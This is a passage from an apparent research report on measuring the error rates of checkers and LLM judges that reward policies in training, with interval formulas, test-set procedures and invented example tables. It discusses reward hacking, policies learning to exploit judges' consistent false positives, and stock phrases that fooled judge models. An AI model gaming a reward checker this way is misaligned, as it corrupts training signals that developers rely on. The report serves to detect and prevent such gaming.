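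Suppose a checker accepts 54 of a component's 60 correct outputs, which include five from each of 12 tasks. If the checker's errors within a task have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 outputs give only as much information about its acceptance rate as 60/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent outputs would.

| Treatment of the 60 outputs | 95% interval for a recall of 90% |
|---|---|
| As independent | 80% to 95% |
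| With an effective sample size of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| Also allowing for only 12 tasks | 67% to 98% |

In the last row, the effective sample size is also multiplied by (1.96/t)², as Anglin recommends, because estimates of the variation between tasks are unreliable when there are few tasks. Here t is the value corresponding to 1.96 in a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of tasks. In Anglin's simulations with 20 writers and about 30 texts each, this adjustment raised the coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval from 93.0% to 94.7%.

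Resampling whole tasks is a common alternative, but it also needs enough tasks. In Qiu's experiments, the intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With a single project they never did, because there was no variation between projects to resample. Estimating the correlation from other data and widening the intervals accordingly worked better, restoring coverage to between 93% and 98%. For these estimates, Qiu used 15 other questions for the mathematics problems and the public results of 10 other systems for SWE-bench. An evaluator with a fixed labelling budget will usually learn more from one or two outputs on each of many tasks than from many outputs on a few.

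### Correcting a measured pass rate

Once an evaluator knows a checker's error rates, they can be used to correct the pass rate it reports, meaning the share of outputs it accepts. The section on VerifyBench used this relationship to estimate a base rate. In terms of the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), it is

corrected pass rate = (measured pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

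The denominator is Youden's J. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add an interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. Before a small-sample adjustment, the variance of the corrected rate θ is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the measured pass rate on n outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs with human labels.

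If a checker has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7, each measured on 100 labelled outputs, and accepts 500 of 1,000 new outputs, the corrected rate is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 33%. Its standard error is 6 points, so the interval runs from about 22% to 45%. A report of the raw 50% would normally give an interval of 47% to 53%, which is too narrow and excludes the corrected rate.

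Nearly three quarters of the variance in this example comes from the true negative rate, so it helps to label more incorrect outputs than correct ones. Lee and colleagues' proposed allocation rule would split the 200 labels into 127 incorrect and 73 correct outputs, which narrows the interval from ±11.7 to ±10.9 points. Checking more new outputs would help less. Even with an unlimited number of new outputs, an interval 10 points wide would take almost 900 labels if they were split equally between correct and incorrect outputs.

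Lee and colleagues suggest that about 200 labels are enough for that width when such a checker accepts 30% of outputs, but their formula gives a width closer to 13 points. The case is also unusually favourable. This checker would accept 30% of outputs if every output were wrong, so the corrected rate is zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because a rate can't be negative.

The samples used to validate the judges of reward hacking are much too small for such a correction. In Biddulph and Carroll's study, the two judges of responses together found 21 of 30 hacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 harmless responses, but each set of 30 contains only about 15 distinct items. If the judges flagged half of all responses, the corrected hacking rate would be (0.5 − 0.1)/0.6 = 67%, with an interval from 40% to 94%. The BAITBENCH audit can't support a correction because it doesn't give the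 two error rates separately.

Labelling a random sample of outputs and ignoring the checker may also be more precise than correcting the checker's rate. In the example with 200 labels, the human labels alone would give an interval of about ±6.5 points, compared with ±11.7 for the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues derive how high the checker's J must be for the correction to be better. If the checker errs equally often in both directions, J must be above 0.71 when half the outputs are correct and above 0.86 when 10% are. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on human votes between chatbot answers, though one did on an easier benchmark.

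The correction is more attractive when an evaluator wants to reuse the same labels for many models or training checkpoints. It stays valid if the base rate changes, because the formula needs only the two error rates, as long as those rates stay the same.

### Sharing error rates between models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, published in May, warns that reusing error rates for two models can produce a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. The reason is visible in the formula. If both pass rates use the same correction, the false positive rate cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

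corrected difference = measured difference / J

For any checker better than chance, J is between 0 and 1, so the correction enlarges the measured difference without changing its sign. If the checker ranks two models in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and widens the gap between them.

Fiedler found that Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, mainly because it accepted so many of Gemma's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

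| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction matches the raw difference divided by the J for Qwen's answers (−12.7/0.38 ≈ −33). Using separate error rates for each model removes the false confidence, but J is so low for Gemma's answers that the interval is almost useless. PPI++ instead starts from the human-labelled pass rate and adjusts it by how much the checker's acceptance rate differs between the labelled sample and the full set. This method relies mostly on the human labels when the checker is weak, so it doesn't divide by a small J. Its estimate has the right direction here, but its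 interval still excludes the true difference.

Testing for equal error rates doesn't make it safe to share a correction between two models either, because a small sample can easily miss a difference large enough to reverse a close comparison. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero, so the data were compatible with equal error rates. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0.

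The same problem can make a policy appear to improve during training. Suppose 30% of its outputs are correct at two checkpoints and the checker's true positive rate stays at 0.9, but its false positive rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 as the mistakes become harder to spot. The measured pass rate rises from 34% to 41%. Correcting both checkpoints with the original error rates gives 30% and 39%, an apparent gain of nine points although the policy hasn't improved. A fresh labelled sample, the remedy from the previous section, reveals the change only if it contains enough incorrect outputs. Detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 incorrect outputs from each checkpoint, by the same calculation as for recalls of 90% and 80%.

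## How the cases compare, and a procedure for building and reporting a test set

The ten test sets in the next table range from 31 to 4,993 labelled cases. The last column gives the smallest component of each set that has a separate result, because that result is usually the least reliable in the breakdown.

| Test set | Size | Source of labels | Share correct | Main metric | Broken down by | Smallest component |
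|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues | 2,000 answers | People | 50% | Accuracy | Form of answer | 500 answers |
| VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues | 1,000 answers | People | 29% | Accuracy | Form of answer | 88 answers |
| USACO-JUDGE, Deng and colleagues | 900 programs | Official tests | 33% | Accuracy, counterexamples found | Difficulty | 270 programs |
| VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues | 4,993 cases, 222 tasks | Construction, checked against official checkers | 31% | Youden's J, averaged by task | Kind of task | 47 tasks |
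| AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues | 516 runs | People, scripts, vote of six models | 45% to 66%, by component | F1 | Seven components | 24 runs |
| AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues | 1,302 runs | Experts | 27% of test runs | Precision | Source benchmark | 64 runs |
| CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues | 246 runs | People | 58% and 16% | Kappa, error rates | Group of annotators | 106 runs |
| HealthBench sample, Plesner and colleagues | 40 tasks | Three models | 38% of criteria | F1 | Difficulty | 20 tasks |
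| Reward-hacking judges, Biddulph and Carroll | 120 items | People | 52% positive | Agreement, kappa | Judge and setting | 15 items |
| BAITBENCH audit, Prasad and colleagues | 31 runs | People | Not published | Agreement | No breakdown | 31 runs |

### Where the test sets agree and differ

Seven of the ten studies rely on people for at least some labels, and nine break down their results. The three without human labels had different reasons. Deng and colleagues could run every program on the official tests, and Yin and colleagues knew the right verdicts because they had built each case. Plesner and colleagues used models to label mainly to save labour, which is harder to defend because those models may share mistakes with the graders under test.

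The test sets also differ, for good reason, in their mix of correct and incorrect responses. A balanced set measures recall and the true negative rate about equally well. Lù and colleagues instead labelled the runs their agents happened to produce. This preserves each benchmark's success rate but leaves only eight successes on AssistantBench, compared with 250 correct answers for each form of answer in VerifyBench.

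Some differences in metric follow from the purpose. Lù and colleagues chose precision for selecting training data, and Yin and colleagues averaged by task because each task has its own checking program. Purpose does not justify using accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard or F1 on AJ-Bench, because a checker that always gives the same verdict scores well on both.

Most of the test sets contain outputs from finished models, not from a policy during training. Biddulph and Carroll come closest to training conditions, because their judges read some reasoning from successive checkpoints of reinforcement learning runs. Plesner and colleagues screened graders on answers from the policy they later trained, but caution that results on fixed answers don't describe a grader's errors as the policy changes.

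### A procedure for building the set

1. Define what earns reward. Annotators and the checker need the same written rule, and it has to settle awkward cases such as a correct answer in the wrong format or a website that blocks the agent. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the developer wants to reward valid reasoning. The rule should also state whether the reward is for a single item or a whole answer, and what the training code does when the checker returns no verdict.

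2. Sample outputs in each component. Most should come from the current policy, because a checker's error rates depend on what it judges. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 checkers for robots, describe one whose accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video and simulated video of the same tasks. Outputs from other models, especially stronger ones, hint at mistakes the policy may make later, but they need their own row in the results. One output from each of many tasks is better than many outputs from a few. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, the eight answers are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

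3. Label without sight of the checker's verdict. Two people should label each output separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and the evaluator should keep the first two labels to calculate agreement. A panel of models protects against mistakes less than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. If models label most of the set, people should still label a random part of it.

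4. Balance the classes and record the original base rate. A random sample from each component gives the base rate. The evaluator then keeps labelling until the rarer class is large enough, which can be slow: at a base rate of 5%, finding 50 correct outputs takes about 1,000 labels. Labelling 50 outputs that the checker accepted and 50 that it rejected would be quicker, but it distorts both rates. Suppose a checker has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and 10% of outputs are correct. In such a sample, its recall would appear to be 98% and its false positive rate 34%. Weighting the two halves by how often the checker accepts and rejects outputs corrects this. Surplus outputs from the commoner class are worth keeping, because they make that class's error rate more precise without affecting the other.

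5. Add valid variants and near misses. A near miss breaks one requirement and meets the rest. Yin and colleagues recommend deriving both kinds of case from the task's requirements, not from a solution that the checker already accepts. Language-model judges also need outputs that contain no answer at all. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Both models are old, but the test is cheap to repeat. The results for all these added cases belong in separate rows, since the evaluator decides how many to include.

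6. Keep tuning data apart from test data. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge of code quality that matched the reference scores on 80% of 15 tuning items but on only 51.9% of all 54 items. If the 54 include the 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 items and a model had scored the rest, so a change of labeller may explain part of the drop. Collot and colleagues likewise recommend separate labels for choosing a cutoff. The split should keep all outputs from one task on the same side. Deng and colleagues chose between versions of their judge using 400 programs for 100 problems, none of which appear in the training or test data.

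7. Run trivial baselines. Wahi also describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions and kept whichever version came closest to the reference scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. It once replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, the software recorded each one as a 3, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. A baseline that always answers 3 would have shown beforehand that the original judge was worse than a constant. For a checker that accepts or rejects, the evaluator should score the two constant verdicts and a simple rule based on length.

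8. Run the checker several times on the same outputs. Suppose a judge always accepts 80% of correct outputs and accepts each of the others half the time. Its recall is 90%, and the standard error from one run on 50 correct outputs is 4.2 points. Averaging many runs lowers this to 2.8 points but no further, because the rest depends on which 50 outputs are in the set. Repetition also shows which false positives are consistent, and those are the ones a policy can most easily learn to exploit.

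9. Renew the set as the policy changes. Wan and colleagues add that outputs from the first and last checkpoints need the same labelling. One way to achieve this is to mix old and new outputs and give them to the same annotators without saying which are which. A developer also needs a signal for when to do this during training. Wahi's system gives a warning when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on held-out ones, and a similar rule would work for a policy if the held-out problems have trusted answers.

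### An invented example with four components

Suppose a developer uses one checker to reward a policy on four kinds of task. The test set has 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs for each kind, and every output comes from a different task. A missing verdict counts as a rejection. All the numbers are invented.

The intervals for recall and the true negative rate are 95% Wilson intervals. The precision intervals combine the endpoints of these two intervals, as in the section on judges of reward hacking, and have a confidence level of at least 90%. They treat the base rates in training as known.

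| Component | Recall | True negative rate | Precision on the test set | Base rate in training | Precision in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | 46/50 = 92% (81–97%) | 41/50 = 82% (69–90%) | 84% (72–91%) | 40% | 77% (64–87%) |
| Web search | 33/50 = 66% (52–78%) | 44/50 = 88% (76–94%) | 85% (69–93%) | 10% | 38% (20–61%) |
| File operations | 44/50 = 88% (76–94%) | 47/50 = 94% (84–98%) | 94% (82–98%) | 60% | 96% (88–99%) |
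| Short answers | 41/50 = 82% (69–90%) | 49/50 = 98% (90–100%) | 98% (87–100%) | 20% | 91% (62–98%) |
| Pooled | 164/200 = 82% (76–87%) | 181/200 = 91% (86–94%) | 90% (84–93%) | 32.5% | 81% |

The four components allow 12 pairwise comparisons, six for recall and six for the true negative rate. Dividing the usual 5% error allowance by 12 gives a threshold of about 0.004 for each. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test and give the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal.

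| Comparison | Gap | p-value | Supported by the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, code interpreter and web search | 26 points | 0.003 | Yes |
| Recall, file operations and web search | 22 points | 0.016 | Only as a single planned comparison |
| True negative rate, short answers and code interpreter | 16 points | 0.016 | Only as a single planned comparison |
| Recall, code interpreter and file operations | 4 points | 0.74 | No |

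The developer can therefore conclude that the checker rejects correct web-search answers more often than correct code-interpreter answers. Most of the remaining ranking could be due to chance. Confirming the 16-point gap at the stricter threshold would take about 90 incorrect outputs in each component, if the true rates equal the measured ones. Confirming the four-point gap would take about 880 correct outputs in each, even at the usual 5% threshold.

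In simulations of choosing between checkers rather than components, Collot and colleagues found that adding labels beyond about 1,000 to 2,000 brought little further benefit. Their simulated judges differed widely in quality, so telling two similar checkers apart could take many more labels.

Precision in training is clearly lower for web search than for the code interpreter because of the base rates, not the checker. The checker's ratio of true to false positive rate is 5.5 on web search and 5.1 on the code interpreter, and its precision on the test set is almost the same for both. In training, 62% of the rewards for web search would go to wrong answers. To raise precision there to 77% without changing recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 12% to about 2%. Starting with easier search tasks in training might help more.

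For short answers, the estimate of 91% precision in training is fragile because it depends on a single false positive. A second one would lower it to 84%.

The pooled row has the narrowest intervals, but it describes an equal mix of the four components. Its recall of 82% greatly overstates recall for web search and understates it for the code interpreter. The 81% precision in training has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 87% and assumes that each component supplies a quarter of the policy's outputs. If web search supplied 70% and the others 10% each, precision in training would be 63%, even though the pooled precision on the test set would still be 90%.

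### Three published reporting lists

In 2026, researchers published three lists of what to report about a checker. Gupta and Joshi's October survey covers rewards for training language models. Fiedler's May guidance covers using a judge to estimate a model's accuracy. Wan and colleagues' September survey proposes nine metrics for robot checkers. Six are for checkers that select runs or policies, and three are for checkers used to train a policy or to control a robot's actions as it runs.

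| Item | Gupta and Joshi | Fiedler | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Both error rates, or J | Both error rates and J | False positives and false negatives separately |
| Uncertainty | Interval | Interval and the sources of randomness it covers | Number of independent runs |
| Outputs judged | The policy's, at the start and end of training | Each model's, when comparing models | Type of run; first and last checkpoints |
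| Deliberate attempts to fool the checker | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missing verdicts | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement between annotators | No | No | Yes |
| Checker's version and settings | Yes | No | No |

Much of the difference comes from the purpose. Fiedler does not deal with a policy that learns to fool the judge, so the guidance has no adversarial test. Fiedler instead recommends reporting the difference in J between the models being compared. Robot runs are expensive and samples are often small, so the number of independent runs is especially informative.

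Gupta and Joshi's option of reporting J alone leaves out too much. The example checker has a J of 0.54 on web search. A checker that accepts 99% of correct outputs and 45% of incorrect ones has the same J, but at a base rate of 10% its precision would be 20%, compared with 38% for the example checker. None of the lists explicitly requires the base rate beside the error rates, although the corrected accuracy in Fiedler's guidance is an estimate of it. Readers can't calculate precision in training without the base rate.

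Wan and colleagues also propose a check on the training run. The developer scores the first and last checkpoints with both the training checker and a panel of checkers not used in training, then divides the gain in the panel's scores by the gain in the training checker's scores. A ratio near one means that the panel's scores rose about as much as the training checker's. In Zhou's experiment, where a model judged its own mathematics answers, using the answer key in place of the panel gives a ratio of about zero. The ratio could be misleadingly high if the panel's models share the training checker's mistakes.

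### A minimal results table

A minimal table can cover the items that appear in at least two of the lists, plus missing verdicts and the base rate. The next table covers these for the web-search component of the invented example, with further invented results for a later checkpoint and the added cases.

| Outputs | Correct accepted | Incorrect rejected | No verdict | Base rate in training | Precision in training |
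|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, start of training | 33/50 = 66% (52–78%) | 44/50 = 88% (76–94%) | 4 | 10% | 38% (20–61%) |
| Policy, end of training | 40/50 = 80% (67–89%) | 36/50 = 72% (58–83%) | 1 | 35% | 61% (46–73%) |
| Valid variants | 21/30 = 70% (52–83%) | – | 0 | – | – |
| Near misses and attacks | – | 19/30 = 63% (46–78%) | 2 | – | – |

Precision in training rises from 38% to 61%, but the checker hasn't become better at separating correct from incorrect answers. J is 0.54 at the start and 0.52 at the end, and precision rises because the base rate is higher. The checker also accepts 14 of the 50 incorrect outputs from the final checkpoint, compared with 6 of 50 from the starting one. That increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08), so the developer should label more incorrect outputs before deciding whether the checker needs work.

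A note below the table should give the details that apply to all of it: the checker's version and settings, the definition of success, the number of tasks, the agreement between annotators before they discussed any output, the variation between repeated runs, and whether a missing verdict counts as a rejection. If the developer adds a pooled row, readers need to know how much each component contributes to it.
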